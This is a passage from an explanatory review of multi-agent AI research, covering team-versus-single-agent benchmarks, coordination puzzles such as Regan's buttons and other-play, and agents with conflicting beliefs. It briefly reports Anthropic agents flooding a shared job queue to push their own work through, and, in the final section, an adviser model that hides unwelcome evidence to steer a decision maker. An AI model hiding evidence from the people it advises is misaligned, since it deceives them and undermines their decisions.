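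Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six published team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, reading, coding and following instructions. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, and each system answered the same 3,302 questions three times. The testing framework, BenchAgent, limits the steps in each agent's run, but a team design can start several runs, so total token use varied widely.

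The single agent answered 76.65% of the questions correctly. EvoAgent, a design that repeatedly revises its agents' prompts, reached 79.70% with 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five designs scored 1.71 to 8.76 points below the single agent. Three of them used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, which may explain some of their losses. But ChatEval scored 1.71 points lower despite using 4.34 times as many tokens. About 65 of EvoAgent's 101 extra correct answers per run came from one set of reasoning puzzles, and it scored 12 points below the single agent on AIME, a mathematics competition.

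Discussion sometimes led a team to abandon a right answer. Fu and colleagues looked at 371 arithmetic problems on which they could identify the first answer that a ChatEval agent gave. In 36 cases the first answer was right but the team's final answer was wrong, while the reverse happened in only 6.

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a much larger gain on tasks designed for teams. The tasks are set in an online role-playing game, where 3 to 20 agents with different skills might have to mine ore, smelt it and forge swords. Teams running on Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0% of the tasks, while a single agent with all the skills and equipment completed 28.6%. However, each agent gets one action per round and the number of rounds is limited, so a team of ten could take ten times as many actions as the single agent. The experiment doesn't show which would do better with the same number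 of actions.

In *AgentWorld*, teams that couldn't send messages completed only 22.9% of the tasks. Giving them a plan written by humans didn't help, and they completed 17.6%. The gap is small, consistent with 8 of 35 tasks versus 6 of 34. Shu and colleagues suggest that silent agents got stuck on steps that depended on teammates because they couldn't check anyone's progress or repair the plan. Mieczkowski and colleagues, by contrast, found that assigning work in advance made coding teams faster, but their preassigned teams gave each chain of dependent functions to one agent.

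Shu and colleagues estimate that only 32% of the actions taken by teams of Gemini agents contributed to a success. This figure overstates the waste because it counts every action in a failed task as useless. In the tasks that succeeded, 61% of the actions contributed.

### Is there a point at which a single agent is good enough?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, had earlier looked for a general rule about when teams help. They compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Depending on the design, agents in a team worked separately, reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or had both a coordinator and direct contact with each other. Teams and single agents were allotted the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so each team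 member had fewer tokens to use than an agent working alone.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
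| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. The 70% loss on PlanCraft is a fall from 56.8% of tasks completed to 17.0%, and the best team design reached only 34.6%.

Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They derived this figure from a regression that estimates how success depends on features of the AI model, task and team. The estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × B, where B is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when B = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%.

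This threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would allow a threshold anywhere from B = −0.31 to B = 0.66. The −0.236 is also uncertain, because it lost statistical significance when Kim and colleagues allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. They describe it as a directional pattern rather than a confirmed effect. In software and command-line work, the rule gave the right direction for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but each combination had only 20 tasks.

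Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that this check counted only the best of the four team designs each time, so a user who has to pick a design in advance may do worse. They tested the rule on customer service, which Kim and colleagues had not covered. In about 7,950 simulated conversations, a single agent or a team had to help a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another used the company's database, and a third advised on policy. Yang and Shi capped the number of tokens a team could write, based on how many the single agent had used. They registered their plan before the experiment.

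On average, the team scored 28 points below the single agent. In two combinations of model and task, the single agent's success rate was low enough for the 45% rule to imply a gain from using a team, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the tools it was planning to use, and this design flaw may explain part of the loss. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the 45% rule than against customer-service teams in general.

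Other results conflict with the rule in both directions. In the Vals AI test, a single Sol agent scored 77.6% and a team still did significantly better, though it cost 2.5 times as much. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, all six team designs beat a single agent that scored 68.5% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. These problems need little interaction with an environment, so the rule may not cover them. It should cover GAIA, a benchmark in which agents search the web and inspect files. On GAIA, all six team designs did worse than a single agent using Qwen3-32B, which scored 30.9%, though Fu and colleagues ran this comparison only once.

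Some evidence fits the rule. In *ST-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific data analysis, a single GPT-5 agent scored only 11.0 out of 100. Nine of ten trained team designs scored higher, up to 32.0, mainly because they produced usable results for more questions. Their usable results met the targets about as often as the single agent's did.

A figure of 45% is thus a poor basis for choosing between a team and a single agent. The broader idea, that a team adds less when one agent already does well, is more plausible because there is less room for improvement. But as Yang and Shi explain, experiments can exaggerate this pattern. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so it looks smaller when the single agent scores high by luck.

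### Which tasks suit a team?

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams of agents had their largest gain over a single agent on Finance Agent and their largest loss on PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues rated the two as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the finance tasks were easier to divide. One agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator could then combine the results.

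To build a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which took a single step, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Steps that must follow one another limit how much time extra agents can save (Amdahl's law). Under a fixed budget, adding agents also leaves less reasoning for each step.

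However, a team can also gain on a task that doesn't split neatly in advance. Later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game depend on what a player learned in earlier ones, so the agents couldn't each take a different level. They could still divide up the search by trying different approaches and then building on whichever worked best. This requires clear feedback during the work, which the games provide whenever an agent completes a level.

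Park and colleagues found no such benefit on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer version of the command-line benchmark. Teams of two completed 60.7% of its 89 tasks, compared with 52.5% for one agent, but when two agents worked separately, at least one succeeded on 62.4%. The official tests run only after the agents have finished, and the checks available earlier can be misleading. In one task, agents must find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue (the one largest in size), but the available check tests only whether a number is an eigenvalue, not whether it is the dominant one. Team members then have no reliable way to tell whose partial solution deserves further work. The separate agents also submitted two answers, while a team submitted only one. With only two trials of the team, the small difference could easily be due to chance.

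Agents also need a large enough budget to find something worth sharing. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's normal allowance of moves among five agents, the team did worse than the single agent and never got past the first level of LP85. Even when each agent had a normal allowance, separate agents were ahead of teams until each had written about 400,000 output tokens, because the teams first had to put effort into coordinating. Budget size may explain some of the difference from the results of Kim and colleagues, whose teams shared an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens among all their members.

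Teams also do better when their members depend little on each other's unfinished work. When Anthropic had agents search for vulnerabilities, an agent that missed a flaw didn't undermine the others' work. Agents coordinated much worse when the company had them build a game together. A long proof has many dependencies, but these do less harm when Lean can check each piece, because once one agent has proved a lemma, the others can use it without reading the proof. The customer-service team had no such check on changes to a customer's records, and its database agent carried out only about a quarter of the planning agent's orders for those changes exactly as written.

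## Why do agents with the same goal and the same beliefs still fail to coordinate?

The customer-service team did badly partly because its agents didn't carry out each other's orders accurately. But agents can fail to coordinate even when they understand the task perfectly and agree about the state of the world. The best joint plan is a Nash equilibrium, but a worse plan may be one too. An agent that expects its partner to follow the worse plan does best by following it too.

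### Regan's two buttons

The philosopher Donald Regan gave an example in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and must decide separately whether to push it. They care equally about the result:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, and the result is 6. If either had pushed alone, the result would have been 0, so each did the best it could given what the other did. But if both had pushed, the result would have been 10. Regan used the case to criticise act utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences, because Whiff and Poof satisfy it whether both push or neither does.

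If Poof pushes with probability p, pushing is worth 10p to Whiff and not pushing is worth 6(1 − p), so Whiff should push when p is above 0.375. An agent with no idea what its partner will do should therefore push. But if neither agent has pushed for a week, each has good evidence that the other won't push today. So neither pushes, which gives both more of the same evidence.

The two robots can get stuck in the same way. They get a payoff of 6 if both go East and 4 if both go West. But if each expects the other to go West, going East would split them up and yield only 1. So both go West, even though they agree about the exits and have predicted each other correctly.

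Regan's solution was cooperative utilitarianism. Each agent should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, to produce the best result possible given what everyone else does. An agent first identifies the other cooperators, predicts what the rest will do, and then does its part in the best plan open to the cooperators. If Whiff and Poof both follow this rule and recognise each other as cooperators, both push. If Poof isn't a cooperator and won't push, Whiff doesn't push either.

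One objection is that agents may be unable to recognise a cooperator. Whether Poof is a cooperator depends on how Poof reasons, including what Poof concludes about Whiff. Regan argued that this isn't a vicious circle, and that no rule about acts alone could guarantee the best result for every group that followed it. But an agent that can't inspect its partner's reasoning has only a probability to rely on, so it must still ask whether p is above 0.375.

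The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that agents should use team reasoning. An agent asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what my partner will do?" It then finds the best combination of actions and does its own part. In Regan's case, team reasoning leads both agents to push.

However, team reasoning works only if the partner does it too. Bacharach's version allows for doubt about this. Suppose each agent reasons as a team member with probability w, and otherwise doesn't push. If the team reasoners push, the expected result is 10w² + 6(1 − w)², which exceeds 6 only when w is above 0.75. In Sugden's version, an agent needs some assurance that the others are reasoning the same way. A designer can provide that assurance when building both agents, but not when building only one.

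Team reasoning also can't settle ties. If two combinations are both worth 10, the question "What should we do?" has two equally good answers.

### Conventions and focal points

People often settle ties by convention. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a convention as a regular behavior that people follow because they expect others to, when another behavior would have worked as well. Driving on the left is an example. Conventions usually come from past experience or an explicit agreement, and agents meeting for the first time may have neither.

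The agents may still have a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place or time. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have been just as good for meeting, but fewer people would have thought of them.

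LLM agents read descriptions in words, so they can use focal points too, but they don't always find the same ones. In the game where Alice signals an animal to Bob with a light, Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play both parts. Many programs tried to use alphabetical order but wrongly put "on" before "off", so they matched "on" with "cat" and "off" with "dog". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which gave the opposite code. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

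In another game, the agents could coordinate on a lever with a slightly higher payoff than the others or on one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Either choice is sensible, but two agents that choose differently fail to coordinate.

### Nine levers that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9

In zero-shot coordination, agents built by separate developers must cooperate the first time they meet, without having trained together or agreed on a plan. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

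Agents that could agree beforehand would pick one of the nine levers that pay 1. But these agents have no shared labels for the levers, so neither can choose "the third lever" and expect the other to do the same. If both choose at random among the nine, they match one time in nine, for an expected payoff of 0.11. Only one lever pays 0.9, so both can find it and get 0.9 every time. That lever would still be the right choice if it paid anything above 0.11.

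Agents usually learn cooperative games through self-play, in which they practise with copies of themselves. In the lever game, agents from one training run might settle on one lever and agents from the next run on another. These agents scored 1 when playing with their own copies but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

Other-play is a change to self-play that prevents agents from relying on such arbitrary choices. It works as follows:

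1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, these are the ways of shuffling the nine levers that pay 1.
2. At the start of each practice game, the training program draws a random relabelling for each agent. The agents play the same game, but under different labels.
3. The program adjusts the agents' policy to increase its average payoff across the relabellings.
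4. After training, the agent uses that policy with strangers.

Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected payoff when the two agents follow policies π₁ and π₂. Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ. The policy "pull lever 3" averages only 0.11, because the partner's lever 3 is the same lever in one case out of nine. No relabelling moves the lever that pays 0.9, so pulling it scores 0.9.

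Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number, and score up to 25 points by playing the cards of each colour in order. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so other-play used these swaps as its symmetries. With a standard self-play method, agents scored 23.97 with the partners they had trained with but 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32. When agents also learned to predict which of their own cards were playable, that score was 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

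Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

### Ties that other-play leaves

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that separate runs of other-play can still produce incompatible agents. In its example, two agents each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 each time they match and lose 1 each time they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other chose.

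The agents can only guess in the first round. If their choices match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan has an expected total of 0.5, because half of all pairs match in the first round and then gain another point, and all other points average out to zero. The two plans score equally under other-play, so one training run may produce an agent that repeats and another an agent that switches. Paired together, those two agents always fail to match in the second round after matching in the first, for an expected total of −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this could explain why other-play agents in Hanabi scored about 8 points less with strangers than with their training partners.

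Treutlein and colleagues also provide a solution, in which each developer trains several agents, ranks them with the same tie-breaking function and keeps the highest-ranked one. They prove that this is optimal for the problem as they formalised it, but they aren't satisfied with it. Their tie-breaking function was a neural network with random weights, which the developers would all have to copy. Developers who can agree on random weights could presumably agree on a convention for the game instead. Treutlein and colleagues would let developers share high-level ideas but not code or random seeds, though they admit that the line between the two is vague.

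Other-play also requires the designer to know the symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends it to learned equivalences that go beyond relabelling. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing symmetries by giving agents a large bonus during training for keeping their choices random. Suppose a pair scores 2 if both agents choose action 1 or both choose action 2, −2 if one chooses action 1 and the other action 2, and 1 if either chooses action 3. If an agent's partner is equally likely to choose action 1 or 2, each of those actions scores 0 on average, so action 3 becomes the best reply. After training, each agent takes whichever action it had come to favour.

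Forkel and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this training always reaches the same policy if the bonus is large enough. But that policy can be bad. In Yokai, a cooperative card game that tests memory, agents trained with a bonus large enough to make every run agree played extremely poorly.

### Hanabi and similar tests in 2025 and 2026

Agents from separate runs can now play Hanabi together almost perfectly, but this doesn't mean that they can play with anyone else. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, compared several methods with four kinds of partner:

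| Method | Copy of itself | Another run of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a large randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, with conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
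| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a partner's earlier moves as if they had been random, so that moves can't acquire secret meanings. Giving Fable's program a written set of conventions that human players use helped it a great deal with the bot that followed those conventions, but lowered its score by about a point with the bots trained on human games. The network in the last row learned through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the program's moves. It was the only one of the five methods that did well with every partner.

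Coding agents, which write and run software, wrote the programs. Each agent had up to two hours to write a program that would play well with unfamiliar partners, but could test it only against itself. In Overcooked V2, where two players share a kitchen, other-play agents from separate runs averaged between −11 and 62 points across six layouts, while Fable's programs averaged between 130 and 218. In one version of Yokai, pairs of Fable's programs scored 6.9, compared with 5.7 for human pairs in a small sample of 25 games.

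Fable could name all six kitchens, so it might have memorized them from its training data. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of them but still beat other-play on every one. Programs written by different models also worked together in two new kitchens. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that general knowledge from training may help models arrive at compatible strategies, as it helps people who have never met.

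LLMs that chose each move themselves did less well at Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, the best of which averaged around 15 points, compared with more than 20 for expert humans. When two different models played together, their score fell between the scores each got with copies of itself. Their scores did not collapse as they did for Hu and colleagues' self-play agents, which fell from 23.97 to 2.52.

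Newer models still make simple mistakes when they have no chance to test their ideas. In Hayler and colleagues' signalling game, Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall between herself and Bob. Bob then sees the animal and guesses correctly, which leaves the pair with 5 points. If Alice signals with the light instead and Bob has to guess what it means, the pair scores 0 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing Alice, removed the wall in only 6% to 11% of trials. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort but did in 74% of trials at high effort.

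Developers could agree on one general rule instead of a separate convention for each game. Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any action that relied on a convention they could swap for an equivalent one. Every pair of models they tested then took the safe option, worth 5. But the rule made agents too cautious in a similar game with ten rounds, where they had time to learn each other's signals. GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself took the safe option every time, so its average score fell from 83 to 50.

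Most of these studies use separate training runs as a stand-in for separate developers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice by varying the technical details of other-play in Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This supports the practice, but the test covered only one game, and the researchers wrote all the versions themselves.

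### Copies of one model

Hayler and colleagues tested whether copies of a model could avoid these problems by choosing whatever seemed natural to them. They told each agent that its partner was the same model, and the results got worse. GPT-5.2, as Alice, removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It usually turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing about the animal from the light.

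Being alike is also a disadvantage when agents need to do different things. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go first. Giving way works well with human drivers, who usually go ahead, but two cars following the same cautious rule can wait indefinitely. To take different roles, copies need something that differs between them, such as an identification number or a random draw.

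Anthropic saw the same problem in its August 2026 experiments with teams of Claude agents. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". Adding each agent's number to the name would have avoided the clash.

In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, so competing goals may explain the congestion as much as poor coordination does. But the agents' similarity probably made the congestion worse, since a strategy that works for one agent can overwhelm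 the system when every agent uses it. Copies also tend to make the same errors, which is a problem when agents check each other's judgment.

In the main game-building experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that each team merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, meaning how much of the files an agent worked on had been written by others.

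Larger teams merged a smaller share of their changes, and the fall was steepest for the two oldest models. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they completed few of these because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files and hardly worked with the others. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

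Keeping to separate files can help, as it did for Mieczkowski and colleagues' preassigned coding teams. But little of one agent's work there depended on another's, whereas the parts of a game have to fit together. All of Anthropic's teams produced bad games, including those with assigned roles or an agent acting as chief executive, so the experiment doesn't show whether Sonnet 5's way of working leads to a better product.

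## How do different world models set well-intentioned agents against each other?

Whiff and Poof both know that pushing together is best, so each would push if it were sure the other would too. But agents with different beliefs may disagree about which plan is best. Each can then expect the team to do badly under its partner's plan, and may resist that plan for the team's good.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same objective can't align their behavior, from conflict, in which agents have different objectives. Different beliefs can produce a mixture of the two, in which agents rank outcomes the same way but rank plans in opposite orders because they disagree about what each plan will lead to.

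### The two exits with different beliefs

Suppose robot A thinks that East is passable with probability 0.8, while robot B thinks the probability is 0.3. The payoffs are the same as before: 10 if both go to the passable exit, 0 if both go to the blocked one, and s if they split up. Each robot knows the other's probability, but they have no time to pool their evidence, and neither changes its mind.

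| Joint action | Expected payoff according to A | Expected payoff according to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both go East | 8 | 3 |
| Both go West | 2 | 7 |
| Split up | s | s |

The robots still share an objective, since any actual result is worth the same to both. But A estimates that changing the plan from East to West would lose 6, while B estimates that it would gain 4.

If s = 1, each robot would rather follow the other than split up, because A expects 2 from going West with B and B expects 3 from going East with A. Going East together and going West together are both Nash equilibria, but the robots disagree about who should follow. If neither gives way, they split up and get 1. A coin toss would settle this without enforcement, because the loser still does better by following than by splitting up.

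If s is between 2 and 3, B would still follow A, but A would no longer follow B, so the only equilibrium is for both to go East. A gets its way because it is more confident than B, whether or not it is better informed.

If s = 4, neither robot is willing to follow the other. A does better by going East whatever B does, since it expects 8 rather than 4 if B goes East, and 4 rather than 2 if B goes West. B does better by going West, since it expects 4 rather than 3 if A goes East, and 7 rather than 4 if A goes West. So they split up and get 4, although both would expect 5 from tossing a coin to choose one exit for both of them ((8 + 2)/2 for A and (3 + 7)/2 for B). This time the toss has to be binding. If the coin came up East, B would rather go West alone for 4 than go East for 3, and if it came up West, A would rather go East alone for 4 than go West for 2.

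Both robots value the toss at 5 because a fair coin picks the passable exit half the time, whichever exit that is. The toss is worth 5 to anyone else for the same reason, so even an observer who knew nothing about the building could tell the robots that splitting up for 4 was a mistake.

When s is above 5, the robots can't agree on an exit even by tossing a weighted coin. Suppose the coin sends them East together with probability λ and West together otherwise. A then expects 2 + 6λ, and B expects 7 − 4λ. With s = 4, both prefer the coin to splitting up if λ is between 1/3 and 3/4. With s = 6, A would insist on a λ of at least 2/3 and B on a λ of at most 1/4. But splitting up is less clearly a mistake when s = 6, because it guarantees 6, and anyone who puts the probability between 0.4 and 0.6 would expect less than that from either exit.

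### When neither agent knows that they disagree

These robots know each other's beliefs. Perhaps more often, each agent works out the best joint plan from its own beliefs, does its own part, and assumes its partner has arrived at the same plan. A would then go East expecting B to come too, and B would go West expecting A to come too. With s = 1, they would get the result both most wanted to avoid, even though neither had refused to compromise.

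*Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two robots try to reach the same point without colliding. They choose the same joint action if they share their observations. Otherwise, each may calculate a different joint action and carry out its own part of it, and the robots can collide. Kundu and colleagues point out that planning methods for robot teams usually assume that all the robots have the same beliefs when they plan, which would require constant data sharing.

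Differences in belief are harmful only when the agents have divergent world models, meaning that the best joint action for their shared objective differs between the models. For example, if B thought East was passable with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, both robots would choose to go East together, and the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 wouldn't matter.

Kundu and colleagues use this fact to reduce communication between robots. In their method, a robot finds the best joint action given its own data. It then checks whether its partner would choose the same action after any observation the partner might have made, and repeats the check for what the partner might think the robot itself has seen. If the joint action is the same in every case, the robots act without exchanging a message. Otherwise they share some data and check again. Kundu and colleagues prove that if messages arrive instantly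 and without errors, two robots will always end up choosing the same joint action, even if their beliefs still differ.

### Undoing each other's work

The two robots make one choice each, but agents on a longer job can keep reversing each other's choices. Suppose two agents can both change a setting in a program. Having it on at the end of the job is worth +1 to the team if some condition holds and −1 if it doesn't, and having it off is worth 0. Agent A thinks the condition holds with probability 0.8, so it values having the setting on at 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. Agent B thinks the probability is 0.3, so it values having the setting on at 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A switches the setting on, B switches it off, and A switches it on again.

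If each switch takes time that lowers the team's payoff by 0.1, every switch still looks worthwhile to the agent making it, as long as that agent expects it to last. After 12 switches the team has lost 1.2, which is more than the setting could have gained. The final setting depends on which agent switched it last, not on which agent was right. A larger loss per switch can help. If each switch lowered the payoff by 0.5, A would still turn the setting on for an expected gain of 0.6, but B would no longer think it worthwhile to turn it off.

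Agents can do more damage if they are able to push harder. In the heater model, suppose both heaters are in one room, which needs a change in heat of x. The team's payoff is:

2x(a₁ + a₂) − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂

Agent 1 expects x to be 1, agent 2 expects it to be −1, and q = 0.8. Agent 1's best choice is a₁ = 1 − 0.8a₂ and agent 2's is a₂ = −1 − 0.8a₁. They begin by changing their heaters by 1 and −1. Agent 1 believes the room is already too cold, so when it sees its partner cooling the room, it increases its own change to 1.8. Agent 2 likewise moves to −1.8. The next changes are 2.44 and −2.44, and the agents eventually settle at 5 and −5. The room ends at its original temperature, but the team's payoff is −10 whatever the true value of x, compared with 0 if both agents had left the heaters alone.

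### Teams with more than one probability model

Team theory originally assumed that all members of a team used the same probabilities. Basar (1985) dropped this assumption in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models*. If the members use different probabilities, each calculates a different expected payoff for the same plan, so the team no longer has a single quantity to maximise. Basar concluded that such a team has to be analysed as a game between its members, even though they all want the same thing.

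Basar's theory covers two agents with quadratic payoffs, like the ones with the heaters. It gives conditions under which the agents will reach a single equilibrium, wherever they start, if each keeps making its best response to the other's latest policy. Each agent needs to know only its own probabilities and its partner's latest policy, not its partner's beliefs. The heater example meets the conditions because each adjustment is only 0.8 times as large as the one before. But the equilibrium isn't necessarily good, and in this example the agents' payoff is −10.

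Basar showed that different beliefs also make it matter who moves first. If the agents have the same probabilities, the best joint policy is the same whether they choose at the same time or one of them leads. Suppose their probabilities differ, and agent 1 has to set its heater first and can't change it afterwards. It knows that agent 2 will work against it, so it turns its heater up by only 0.56, and agent 2 then turns its own down by 1.44. Agent 1 expects a payoff of −2.89 and agent 2 expects 0.67. Both prefer this to the −10 they would get by responding to each other until they settled.

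Disagreement can also complicate the solution. Basar found that a leader's best rule, which is linear in an ordinary quadratic team, is generally nonlinear when the agents disagree about how variable their normally distributed observations are.

In Basar's model, the agents never revise their priors. This is a strong assumption, because an agent that saw its partner cooling the room harder and harder might reasonably wonder whether the partner knew something it didn't. Basar also assumes that the agents' models have enough in common for game theory to apply. *Recursive algorithms for optimal solutions of stochastic teams* (1985) warns that models built separately by different agents are in general not compatible.

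Different priors can also stop agents from sharing information. *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game* (Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel, 2019) studies a transmitter that chooses one signal for each of two possible states of the world, and a receiver that must guess the state from a noisy version of the signal. If the two have the same priors and the same costs for each kind of error, the best signals are informative in all but trivial cases. If only their priors differ, the transmitter may prefer to send the same signal in both states, so the receiver learns nothing from it.

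For example, suppose both agents' only goal is for the receiver to guess correctly. The transmitter thinks the first state has a probability of 0.95, the receiver thinks 0.6, and the channel is so noisy that the two signals can be at most one standard deviation of the noise apart. Without any information, the receiver always guesses the first state, and the transmitter expects this guess to be wrong 5% of the time. The transmitter expects that even the clearest signals it could send would raise the error rate to 20%, because the noise would often mislead the receiver. By the receiver's probabilities, the same signals would reduce the error rate from 40% to 29%. If the transmitter can commit to its signals in advance, it will therefore send nothing useful, because it wants the receiver to be right.

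Sarıtas and colleagues found that when the transmitter commits first, even a small departure from shared priors and costs can change the solution abruptly. The solution is more robust when both agents choose at the same time.

### Can a difference of opinion help?

Economists have also found an advantage in different beliefs. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a decision maker who consults an adviser. Both want the decision to fit the true state of the world, but they start with different opinions about what that state is. The adviser is more likely to find evidence the harder it works, and it can hide what it finds but can't falsify it.

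An adviser who disagrees with the decision maker works harder than a like-minded one, partly because it hopes to persuade the decision maker. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) explain why it expects to succeed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Roughly, when two agents have different priors, each expects that better evidence will, on average, bring the other's belief closer to its own prior.

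Suppose the two robots are about to read a sensor that identifies the passable exit correctly 80% of the time. If it indicates East, B's probability for East will rise from 0.3 to 0.63, and if it indicates West, B's probability will fall to 0.10. A thinks the sensor will probably indicate East, so it expects B's probability to average 0.46 after the reading. B expects A's probability to fall from 0.8 to an average of 0.67. Each robot wants to read the sensor because it expects the reading to move its partner's belief toward its own.

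The adviser in Che and Kartik's model has a second reason to look for evidence. If it reports nothing, the decision maker may suspect it of hiding unwelcome evidence and change the decision accordingly. The adviser can avoid this suspicion by finding evidence it is willing to show.

The suspicion is justified, because an adviser with a different opinion does hide evidence. Suppose the adviser thinks that East is passable with probability 0.8, and the decision maker, who will choose an exit for both of them, thinks 0.6, so both favor East. The adviser then finds a clue that is twice as likely if West is the passable exit. The clue lowers the adviser's probability for East to 0.67, so it still wants to go East. But it would lower the decision maker's to 0.43, and the decision maker would take them both West. By the adviser's estimate, hiding the clue raises their expected payoff from 3.3 to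 6.7, unless the decision maker infers from the adviser's silence that it is hiding such a clue.

Che and Kartik conclude that a decision maker who can choose among many advisers should pick one who disagrees slightly. Such an adviser hides very little information but works noticeably harder because it wants to persuade the decision maker. The decision maker must keep the final say, since an adviser who makes the decision has nobody to persuade and loses that reason to work harder.

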